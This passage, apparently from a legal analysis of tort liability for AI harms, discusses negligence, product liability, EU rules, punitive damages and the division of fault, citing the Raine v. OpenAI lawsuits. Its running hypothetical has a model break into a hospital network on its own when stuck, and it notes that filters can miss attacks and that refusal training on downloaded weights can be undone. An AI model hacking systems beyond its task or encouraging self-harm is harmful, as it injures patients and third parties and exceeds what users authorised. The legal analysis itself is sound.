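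Proving that a missing test caused the harm is harder. The hospital has to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have prevented the attack. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have shown.

Ramakrishnan thinks proving causation is less difficult than it looks, because courts often accept weaker proof of it when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain learned that a sailor had gone missing, probably overboard, and did not turn back to search. No one had seen the sailor for more than five hours, so a search might well have failed, but the court still made the shipping company pay in full. A developer that never looked for a danger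 resembles the captain who never searched.

If the developer has kept the model, the hospital can have the missing test run during the lawsuit, whereas the plaintiff in *Valentine* could not go back and begin a 10-year study of implants. The hospital's experts could switch off the safeguards, repeat the 20 runs and count the break-ins. This would largely settle what the test would have shown, but not what the developer would have done about the result. The company's written danger thresholds might help answer that second question.

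### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit about AI testing alleges that OpenAI did too little of it before releasing GPT-4o. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on that model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarises, Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google's Gemini by one day. The parents allege that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

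OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and cited a published scorecard as proof that the model had passed. It also alleged that the teenager already had a mental illness, which is relevant to causation.

The parents' account and OpenAI's are partly compatible, since a model can pass a test that was too short or measured the wrong thing. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might therefore pass a test of short exchanges, yet its safeguards might still fail for someone who talked to it for months. The parents would have to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably have exposed this weakness. They could try to show this by testing GPT-4o now, but they would also have to persuade a jury that a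 careful company would have thought to test long conversations in the spring of 2024.

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of *Raine* with similar lawsuits so that one court could handle their shared legal questions and exchange of evidence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 lawsuits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, overseen by Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families mostly claim negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. OpenAI argues that strict product liability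 does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

### Releasing a model that is too dangerous

Testing sometimes reveals a danger that no available safeguard can reduce enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a diet-drug case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court saw the duty of a company in this position as a continuum. Depending on the known risk, the company may have to give a warning, strengthen it, keep the drug off the market or withdraw it.

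An AI developer has more options than a drug company. It can give a model to a few trusted customers, disable some functions, or delay release until its safeguards improve. OpenAI used some of these measures with GPT-6 Astra. The hospital can therefore argue that the developer released the model too early or too widely, without having to show that nobody should ever use it.

Delay can count as a precaution under Hand's formula. Suppose that waiting three months for better safeguards would cut the risk of a $20 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The delay would reduce the expected harm by $300 million. If the delay cost the developer and the public less than that, including the benefits users would miss, releasing the model immediately would be negligent.

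A test that finds a dangerous capability can show a developer that it needs to delay release, which it might not otherwise have known. If the developer releases the model anyway, it may have to explain why it did not wait.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Even with the developer's logs, the hospital may have trouble proving carelessness, because it needs experts who can explain the logs to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the qualified experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Others work for testing organisations that depend on those developers for access to models.

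Tort law sometimes lets plaintiffs win without direct evidence of what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not explain how it had happened, but the court let him win because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

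Ramakrishnan proposes extending this idea to AI. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take a negligence claim to the jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find the developer liable but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or as conduct that violates clear safety expectations.

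Under either definition, the hospital could probably use the doctrine if the model broke in while collecting data for an innocent user, though the hospital's position would be weaker if a criminal had ordered the attack. The developer would then need evidence that it had taken care, and its test records would be the obvious source. A developer that had never tested the model would have much less evidence to show the jury.

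One objection is that negligence trials are useful because they force plaintiffs to uncover what companies knew, and plaintiffs might stop investigating if they could win by showing only that a model misbehaved. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others, and that plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The detailed allegations about testing in *Raine* support the second point.

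Under the proposal, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and courts would still have to decide which failures are egregious enough. That decision would be easy for a model that encourages a teenager to kill himself, but much harder for an agent that looks through a folder it was not told to open.

### Is a model a product?

If a model is legally a product, the patient can also bring a product liability claim. Courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods and excluded services, such as those of doctors and accountants. AI software resembles a product because a company offers it to millions of people in much the same form, but it also resembles a service because the company runs and changes it continually.

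Early decisions conflict on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product when it refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the point. National Law Review contrasts two social media rulings. A California state court found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state considered each disputed function separately.

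Sharkey would decide whether software is a product by asking whether it exposes society to grave, widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. That test would bring powerful models within product liability, but it defines a product by the size of the danger it poses. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) takes a more flexible view. It argues that treating all AI as a product, or all AI as a service, will usually be unworkable, and that different harms need different rules.

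Most product liability law now closely resembles negligence, so the choice between them matters less than it might seem. But product liability generally requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing or that someone stole from the developer. Hugging Face, for instance, could not easily bring a product claim over a research model that OpenAI had not released or supplied to anyone. These gaps are important, and Ramakrishnan regards them as one reason to keep negligence as the main rule.

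### Defective designs

A product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous, even when the manufacturer follows it perfectly. Most American courts compare the design's risks with its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) also generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

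California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test for design defects. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could help a plaintiff considerably if an AI model counts as a product, because a developer that had done little testing would struggle to prove anything about the model's risks.

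A plaintiff may also find the alternative design in the developer's evaluations. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards, and a developer may compare dozens of such versions before choosing one. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had tested a stricter filter that blocked almost every network attack, but rejected it because it also blocked many legitimate security tasks. The patient's lawyers would present the rejected version as the safer design. The developer could answer with figures on how much legitimate work the filter would have blocked, which it would have only because it ran the comparison.

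The *Restatement* assesses risks that were foreseeable when the company sold the product. A comment to section 2 makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before sale and treats them as knowing what that testing would have revealed. A developer that skipped an ordinary hacking test is therefore in much the same legal position as one that ran the test and saw the break-ins, if the plaintiff can show what the result would have been.

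### Warnings before and after release

Manufacturers must also warn about dangers that are not obvious. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available. A test can turn a suspected risk into a known one that the company has to disclose.

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. If the model attacked the hospital on its own initiative, the developer could have warned users that it sometimes breaks into other systems when it gets stuck. A careful user might then have limited its internet access. A warning would do little good in the misuse case, because the user wanted the attack to succeed.

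The duty can continue after release. Under section 10 of the *Products Liability* Restatement, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller in its position would do so. This depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on what it tells them.
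- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions are often hard to meet for an old lawnmower that has passed through several owners, but much easier for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can message every account in minutes. A developer that has published the model's weights may not know who has them, but it can still post a public warning, which other companies that distribute the model can pass on.

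Sharkey concludes that developers cannot ignore risks that emerge after release, even if they red-teamed their models beforehand and documented the work. A warning may not be enough, since under ordinary negligence law a jury could decide that a careful company would have added a filter or suspended the model.

### Could the law penalise safety measures?

Product liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. A bottle with a hairline crack is defective even if the factory was as careful as possible. Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) that this rule could have a perverse effect on AI.

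The *Third Restatement* treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag, for example, is designed to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical conditions. If it works as designed and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers often write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harmful output that gets through the filter then departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, even if the filter is very good and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax".

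In the hospital example, a developer that told its filter to block all network attacks would be strictly liable when one got through. If it had never installed a filter, there would be no such intention for the product to depart from, although the developer might well lose a design defect claim. Geistfeld blames this difference on the way the *Third Restatement* set aside an older test based on consumers' expectations.

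Courts could avoid the problem by distinguishing a filter's goal from its design. Engineers know that no filter catches everything, and a developer can test how often its filter fails. If a developer finds before release that its filter misses 0.5% of attacks, and records this in the system card, it can argue that occasional misses are part of the design. The jury would then have to decide whether a 0.5% miss rate was acceptable, which is a question about design rather than manufacturing. Without such a measurement, the developer would have less evidence that it intended anything other than a perfect filter.

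### The new European rules

The European Union's *Product Liability Directive* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and older ones generally remain under the 1985 rules. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

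Only individuals can claim under the directive, so in an equivalent European case the injured patient could claim, but the hospital could not claim for its equipment. The patient would have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To judge this, courts consider reasonably foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

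A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. EU countries may limit or remove this defence. Where it applies, the manufacturer must prove this for the time of release and for any later period in which it still controlled the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect before the attack, or before the developer gave up control.

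A manufacturer cannot claim the defence that a defect was undiscoverable merely because it did not know about the defect itself. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same defence in the 1985 directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A developer that skipped a well-known hacking test could not rely on the defence. Neither could one that ran the test and saw six break-ins, at least if the defect was the model's readiness to carry out such attacks.

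An English decision on the 1985 rules, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that a developer would fail if it argued that the real defect was an undiscovered gap in its filter. The authorities in that case knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the defence was no longer available once the general risk was known. A developer that knows its filters sometimes let attacks through is in a similar position, even if it cannot predict which prompt will succeed.

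A developer can still lose the defence because of what its own test finds. Suppose it invents a new evaluation and discovers a danger that no published method could have revealed. It can no longer argue that the danger was undiscoverable, though rivals without access to the method could still argue this about their own similar models. Once the developer publishes the method, its rivals also lose the defence for any models they still control.

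The directive also makes test results easier to obtain. In many European countries, parties to a lawsuit have had far weaker rights to each other's documents than in the United States. A claimant who makes a plausible case can now ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm.

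These presumptions help the patient less when the company never ran the test, because there are no results to disclose. But a court might treat the missing test as a breach of a mandatory safety rule, since the EU's *AI Act* requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The directive also allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a good testing record would help it do so.

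### Punitive damages

A developer's knowledge of a danger can matter most when a jury considers punitive damages. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a court may award them for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's rights. In California, a plaintiff who relies on recklessness must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted despicably and consciously disregarded others' safety. Ordinary damages require a lower standard of proof.

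*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how a company's own tests can support punitive damages. A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in fairly slow collisions, and engineers knew of fixes that cost only a few dollars per car, but managers went ahead without them. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount.

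The tests hurt Ford because the company knew what they showed and did little about it. In the hospital example, the developer also found a danger, but it added safeguards, tested the model again and saw no break-ins in 20 runs. A jury might find this testing inadequate and award ordinary damages, but it would have much less reason to find conscious disregard. The developer's conduct would be much closer to Ford's if it had released the model without safeguards after seeing the six break-ins, or if it had responded to customer complaints by removing a filter it knew was working.

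Ramakrishnan warns that a developer could invite punitive damages by arguing that nobody knew how to make its model safer. A better defence is that the company measured the remaining risk and had good reasons to think it was small.

The US Constitution limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of 10 or more times the compensatory damages would be valid, and that a much lower ratio may be the limit when the compensatory damages are substantial. If the hospital and its patient received $20 million in compensation, punitive damages at a ratio of one to one would bring the developer's total to $40 million, and nine to one would bring it to $200 million.

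In *Raine*, the family alleges that Altman, the company's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers. If he did, the family would have evidence about the state of mind of someone senior enough to expose the company to punitive damages. But a request for more testing is not a finding that the model is dangerous, and the family would still have to prove that Altman knew enough about the risk to disregard it consciously.

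A company that never looked for a danger may also face punitive damages if it had warnings of one. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), a woman who had suffered toxic shock syndrome sued the maker of her tampons. A California appeals court found enough evidence for punitive damages because the company had tested the product inadequately and had not properly followed up customers' complaints of infections. A developer that cancels a test of a model's hacking ability because its engineers expect a bad result would be taking a similar risk, especially if one of them has put that expectation in an email.

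## How knowledge divides liability among developers, deployers and users

The hospital example has so far involved only the developer, but a model often reaches its users through another business. Suppose a software company, the deployer, builds the model into a research assistant, and the model breaks into the hospital while a customer is using the assistant. The hospital would probably sue the developer, the deployer and the user. Any of the three might have prevented the attack. How much each has to pay will depend partly on what it knew and whether it could have acted on that knowledge.

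### Owners, keepers and landlords

Several people can be liable for the same animal. Sections 22 and 23 of the *Restatement (Third)*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, apply to an animal's "owner or possessor". Simons notes that the earlier rule on wild animals covered only possessors. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (Judicial Council of California, 2003), also covers anyone who keeps or controls the animal.

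Under the wild-animal rule, an animal's owner or possessor is strictly liable for the harm it causes. A developer that hosts its own model is like both, but a deployer that decides which tools and data the model can use also has some control over it. The deployer might therefore be strictly liable even if the developer had not told it about the dangerous capability.

Knowledge matters more in dog-bite cases, at least for people who don't own the dog. California's dog-bite statute makes owners liable whatever they knew. Anyone else, even a keeper, is liable only if they knew the dog was vicious, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of *Lundy v. California Realty*. The defendants had rented a house to the owner of a German shepherd, and the court would not infer that they knew the dog was dangerous just because they knew its name was Thunder. The Center's summary of *Yuzon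 v. Collins* (2004) describes another landlord who won because he had no actual knowledge, although an expert said he should have known.

A homeowner who let a contractor's pit bull run loose on his property had less protection from liability than a landlord would. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of *Salinas v. Martin* (2008) draws this contrast, and the law firm KMTG reports that the homeowner could be liable because the risk was foreseeable and he could have prevented it. A landlord has handed the property over to a tenant, but this homeowner still controlled his yard. A deployer that sets the model's permissions resembles the homeowner, while a company that merely rents servers to the deployer is more like the landlord.

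### When a dangerous dog changes hands

In New York, an owner who gives an animal to someone else must tell them about any vicious characteristics that the owner knows of or could discover with reasonable care. The owner is not liable if the recipient is told about them or finds out independently before the injury. New York Appellate Digest's *Even If Animal Shelter Failed to Inform Plaintiff* describes a 2016 decision about a woman who adopted a dog from a shelter. She said the shelter had not told her that the dog had bitten someone in the face. The dog behaved aggressively in her home and bit her in July 2012. The shelter was not liable when the dog bit her again in September, because by then she knew it was aggressive.

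The court said the reason for telling the new keeper is to let them take precautions for themselves and others. A dog owner can do so by buying a muzzle, but the same reasoning applies to a deployer only if the deployer can change something that affects the risk.

Some courts also expect whoever hands over the animal to look into its past. In *Brown v. Southside Animal Shelter* (2020), a dog had seriously injured a two-year-old boy in an earlier adoptive home, and a county shelter had recorded the attack, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Dangerous Dog*. Southside later gave the dog to another family. It argued that it had not known the dog was vicious, but the Indiana Court of Appeals held that the family did not have to prove that Southside actually knew, as Dog Bite Law's *The Gavel Comes Down on “Dog Laundering”* reports. Dog Bite Law's *Liability for Adopting-Out Dogs*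 adds that a shelter must try to learn about a dog's temperament and disclose what it learns. A shelter has a better defence when there is little to find. Animal People's *Verdicts split in recent cases with implications for animal shelter liability* (2011) describes a Missouri case in which an adopter was liable for an attack by a dog with no known history of biting, but the shelter was not.

In these cases the injured person was often the new keeper, whereas the hospital is in the position of a neighbour. The California Court of Appeal's *Long v. City of Exeter* (2024) shows how hard it is to decide what the previous owner owes to neighbours. A police department sold Neo, an attack-trained dog, to his handler, who was leaving for another force. The handler kept Neo as a pet. Six months later the dog escaped from the yard, killed one neighbour and permanently injured another. Neither the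 police chief nor the supervisor of the dog unit had specifically told the handler that Neo would stay dangerous in retirement and should be kennelled when nobody was there to control him. The supervisor thought the handler's training had been warning enough.

The jury awarded $19.5 million and assigned 83.5% of the fault to the chief and the supervisor and 16.5% to the handler. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the danger came from how the handler kept the dog, and that the department had no duty to protect the neighbours from his carelessness by warning him. The state's Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to reconsider, and it reached the same result. California does not allow lawyers to cite the opinion as precedent.

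A developer could similarly argue that the danger came from a careless deployer. But under the same opinion, a defendant whose own conduct creates or increases a risk owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. A developer trains the model and usually keeps running it after the deployer has signed up, so it would have more difficulty than the police department in arguing that it did not contribute to the risk.

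### Telling the deployer

Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second)*, someone who supplies a thing for others to use is liable for physical harm if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the thing is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to think the users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them. The rule also protects people whom the use is likely to endanger, such as a hospital's patient. A court would first have to accept that giving a deployer online access to a model counts as supplying a thing. Supply is easier to argue when the deployer receives a copy of the model.

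A supplier can sometimes rely on a business customer to warn the final users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court allowed this defence if the customer has been adequately warned or is already well informed, and the supplier reasonably relies on the customer to pass the warning on. The supplier in that case had sold asbestos to Johns-Manville, which had long experience with the material, but the supplier lost because the evidence did not establish that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A developer that wanted to use this defence should therefore tell the deployer what it found and agree on who will warn users, because a line in the terms of service about unexpected behaviour would not be enough.

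Disclosure protects a developer much better if the deployer can act on it. Suppose that attacks through one deployer's product carry an expected loss of $1 million, and that the deployer could avoid 80% of it by limiting the model's internet access. A warning costs almost nothing and would reduce the expected loss to $200,000. An extra filter that costs the developer $300,000 and halves the remaining loss would then prevent only $100,000 in losses, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. But if the deployer had no control over internet access, the expected loss would still be $1 million after the warning. The filter would then prevent $500,000 in losses, and the developer would be careless to omit it.

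A deployer that receives a warning takes on more responsibility. Gabison and Xian (2025) suggest in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that businesses could be liable for choosing AI agents carelessly or failing to supervise them, as employers can be with human workers. A deployer that knew about the six break-ins and still gave the model unrestricted internet access could well face both claims. One that did not know about them would have a better defence, provided it had made ordinary checks before choosing the model.

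Responsibility also shifts when a deployer changes the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that receives a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed as a result, the university should be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The developer might also be liable if it knew that fine-tuning tended to weaken the model's safeguards and kept this from the university.

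### Telling the public, or nobody

A developer can also publish its findings in a system card. A general statement that the model can break into networks is of little use to a hospital, which already knows that hackers are a threat. A notice that identifies a particular flaw the model can exploit in the hospital's software and explains how to fix it is far more useful. If the hospital ignored such a notice for months, a jury could reduce the hospital's damages because of its carelessness. Section 25 of the *Restatement (Third)* allows this even in strict liability claims.

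A detailed notice could also help attackers. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the software's maker and the operators of critical systems first, or by giving them early access to the model so they can fix flaws before its general release. The more warning defenders have, the more of the remaining responsibility may fall on those who did not act on it, though a small hospital with no security team might reasonably take longer to act than a bank.

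If the developer tells nobody about the dangerous capability, it keeps most of the responsibility, because the deployer can say it had no reason to restrict the model and the hospital can say it had no reason to prepare. In *Priebe v. Nelson*, the California Supreme Court held that a kennel worker could not use the state's dog-bite statute because she had accepted the ordinary risk of bites in her job. She could still claim under the common law's strict liability rule if the owner knew the dog was vicious and had not told her, because his silence would have exposed her to a risk she had not accepted.

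### When the user is a criminal

If a user deliberately attacks the hospital, the main question is whether that crime relieves the companies of responsibility.

A user's crime does not automatically relieve the developer of liability. Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)*, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's wrongdoing. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, if the likelihood of a crime is what makes the conduct careless, the crime does not excuse whoever was careless. A developer that removed a working filter against hacking could not escape liability on the ground that a hacker exploited its removal.

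Courts are wary of extending this principle too far. A comment to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, says that judges should consider public policy before they let juries blame shops for what customers do with cars or guns. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. But the Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

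For most uses, a general-purpose model is more like a car than like anthrax. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal cryptocurrency, Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that its developer should be liable just for making the theft possible. A model that can break into a hospital by itself is more like anthrax, and testing can show the developer which kind of model it has. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan rejects this, though he accepts that courts may need to limit developers' duty so that they do not withdraw useful abilities.

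Knowledge about the user can matter as much as knowledge about the model. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a person who supplies something can be liable for the resulting harm if they knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. If the customer who attacked the hospital had already tried to break into two clinics, whichever company could see those attempts would have had good reason to close the account. The deployer might have seen them because it knows its customers' names, or the developer might have because it can see what the model is doing across thousands of accounts. If each saw only half of the pattern, they would probably dispute which of them should have asked the other for information.

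### Releasing the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a dangerous user. Its filters and monitoring don't cover copies run on other people's servers, and a hostile user can easily undo the refusal training.

When a model can be downloaded, the tests run with its safeguards off matter more. The six break-ins in those tests were a poor guide to the risk from a hosted model, but they are close to what an attacker can get from a downloaded one. The 20 clean runs with the safeguards on do little to help the developer unless it can show that the safeguards are hard to remove. Someone who deliberately removes them bears a large share of the blame, but a developer that expected this cannot claim it was unforeseeable.

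Product liability might not apply to a model released for free. Ramakrishnan thinks a court might treat a free release as commercial distribution if the developer meant it to bring in business elsewhere, but almost certainly wouldn't if the developer had no commercial motive. He warns against simply extending product liability to non-commercial releases, because a hobbyist who put the model into a small free app could then be liable for its defects too. Negligence would cover the developer's decision to release the model in either case, unless a court made an exception.

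The developer could argue that the release was reasonable because it let independent researchers examine the model and helped defenders find flaws. That argument is stronger if equally capable models are already free to download, since an attacker would gain little from one more. It is weaker if the developer could have achieved most of the benefit by giving the weights only to trusted researchers.

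The hospital may never get to have this argument, because an attacker who runs a downloaded copy can delete the records, and the hospital may then be unable to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a selfish reason to make a model downloadable, which is the riskier form of release. Negligence law gives the developer some reason not to, because a jury can treat that choice itself as careless.

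### Dividing the bill

A jury that finds several parties liable usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Under section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, one factor in setting the percentages is how aware each party was of the risk. A developer that knew about the break-ins may therefore receive a very different share from a deployer that didn't, even for the same attack.

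Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages from one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Many states mix the two, and the difference can be large when the defendant most at fault has no money. Suppose the patient has $4 million in medical bills and lost income and $6 million in pain and suffering. The jury assigns 75% of the fault to the user who ordered the attack, 15% to the developer and 10% to the deployer, and the user cannot pay.

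| Rule | Most the patient can collect from the developer |
|---|---|
| Several liability only | $1.5 million |
| California's mixed rule: all financial losses, but only the developer's own share of pain and suffering | $4.9 million |
| Section 14 of the Apportionment Restatement: a party that failed to guard against a specific intentional wrong also pays the wrongdoer's share | At least $9 million |

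Legislatures could divide liability differently. Porcaro would let victims recover full damages from either the host or the user, while the Future of Life Institute's model bill would exempt deployers.

If the model attacked the hospital on its own, the companies cannot ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault, because it is not a legal person. A California statute that Ramakrishnan cites also stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but each company can still argue that the others were at fault.

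Companies can agree in advance who will pay for harm. Gabison and Xian see a case for holding AI providers liable, since users often cannot detect or fix a defect, but note that providers cannot foresee everything their customers will do. They suggest that providers and customers divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have settled what each would owe without one. Such contracts often include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's liability.

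The hospital can still sue either company despite an indemnity between them, because it never signed the contract. An indemnity is also worth only what the party that gave it can pay. Neo's handler had promised to indemnify the city for any liability arising from his ownership of the dog, but few police officers could pay a $19.5 million judgment. Courts generally want clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's negligence. A developer that hid its findings to get an indemnity could also lose it, because the deployer would argue that it had agreed to cover a risk the developer had deliberately misdescribed.

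### Users and bystanders

Section 24(a) of the *Restatement (Third)* excludes from strict liability claims by people injured by an animal or activity if they came into contact with it, or close to it, to get some benefit. A neighbour injured by an animal that escapes from a zoo can rely on strict liability, but an injured visitor to the zoo cannot. According to Simons, this is because strict liability fits best where one party gets the benefit and another suffers the harm. The excluded person can still sue for negligence. A vet who is bitten, for instance, could claim that the dog's owner should have mentioned its tendency to bite.

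If courts treated AI models like wild animals or explosives, section 24 would probably apply differently to users and bystanders. A user whose AI research assistant wiped their computer would have to prove negligence, because they were using the model for its benefits. The hospital was not seeking any benefit from the model, so it could rely on strict liability.

The line is less clear if the hospital also uses the model, say to write up patients' notes. Section 24 applies only if the harm results from the contact that the victim sought. The hospital's own use would therefore be irrelevant if the attack came over the internet from a stranger's account, but the hospital would be more like the zoo visitor if its note-writing assistant caused the damage from inside.

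A patient might be a bystander when a hospital uses AI on them. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI on them, and argues that liability rules should reflect how much control each has. A patient who comes in for an operation is seeking a benefit from the hospital, but can hardly be said to be seeking one from a model they have never heard of.

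### Outside evaluators

Evaluators might also have prevented the attack. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second)*, someone who undertakes a service for another party, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third parties, can be liable to them for physical harm if they do it carelessly. One of the following must also be true:

- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The evaluator had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party.
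- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the evaluator.

There is some precedent for suing testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let a claim go ahead against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

An AI evaluator would be most exposed to liability if it tested carelessly, reported that the model was safe, and knew that the developer had cancelled its own tests as a result. It would be much less exposed if it had agreed to spend two weeks on a narrow set of tasks and stated those limits clearly in its report. An evaluator can miss a danger without being careless, since competent testers can get different results from the same model.

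An evaluator that finds a danger and reports it to the developer has usually done what it promised. If the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator probably has no duty to warn potential victims such as hospitals, because American law does not generally require people to warn strangers about a danger they did not create. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) for psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone, based on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. An evaluator that tests software for a fee would not obviously have such a relationship with the developer or with any of the thousands of organisations that the model might attack.

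An evaluator that has agreed to report its findings takes a much greater legal risk by telling nobody, not even the developer, than an independent researcher does. The developer might release the model because it has heard of no problems, and section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers that sort of reliance. An independent researcher who tests a public model out of curiosity has made no promise to report and could probably stay silent.

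Evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a trusted tester a copy of an unreleased model, which a malicious employee of the tester then steals. If reasonable checks on the tester would have revealed the problem, the developer could be liable for negligence, even though it never sold the model. The tester might also be liable for its own security failures.

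### The hospital example with three defendants

The table below shows who would probably have to pay the injured patient under negligence law if the model ran on the developer's servers. In cases where a user ordered the attack, the danger each party knew about is the model's ability to break into networks. In cases where the model acted on its own, the danger is its tendency to break in without being asked.

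| Who knew of the danger | A user ordered the attack | The model attacked on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The user, who may have no money. The developer too, if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack. Probably not the deployer, unless it ignored signs that this user was dangerous. | Mainly the developer. The deployer only if ordinary checks would have revealed the tendency. Probably not the user. |
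| Developer and deployer | The user, and either company if it could reasonably have blocked the attack. | Probably both companies. The deployer's share grows if it had a specific warning and could have limited the model's access. |
| Nobody | The user. Either company only if it should have discovered the danger and could then have stopped the attack. | The developer, if a careful company would have run a test that revealed the tendency. Otherwise the patient probably bears the loss, unless the court applies a form of strict liability that does not depend on knowledge. |

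## Why a liability rule can make ignorance cheaper than testing

A developer can estimate what a test might cost it before deciding whether to run it. If the developer is liable only for dangers it knows about, finding one can make it pay for harm that third parties would otherwise have borne. A short calculation shows when not testing is cheaper.

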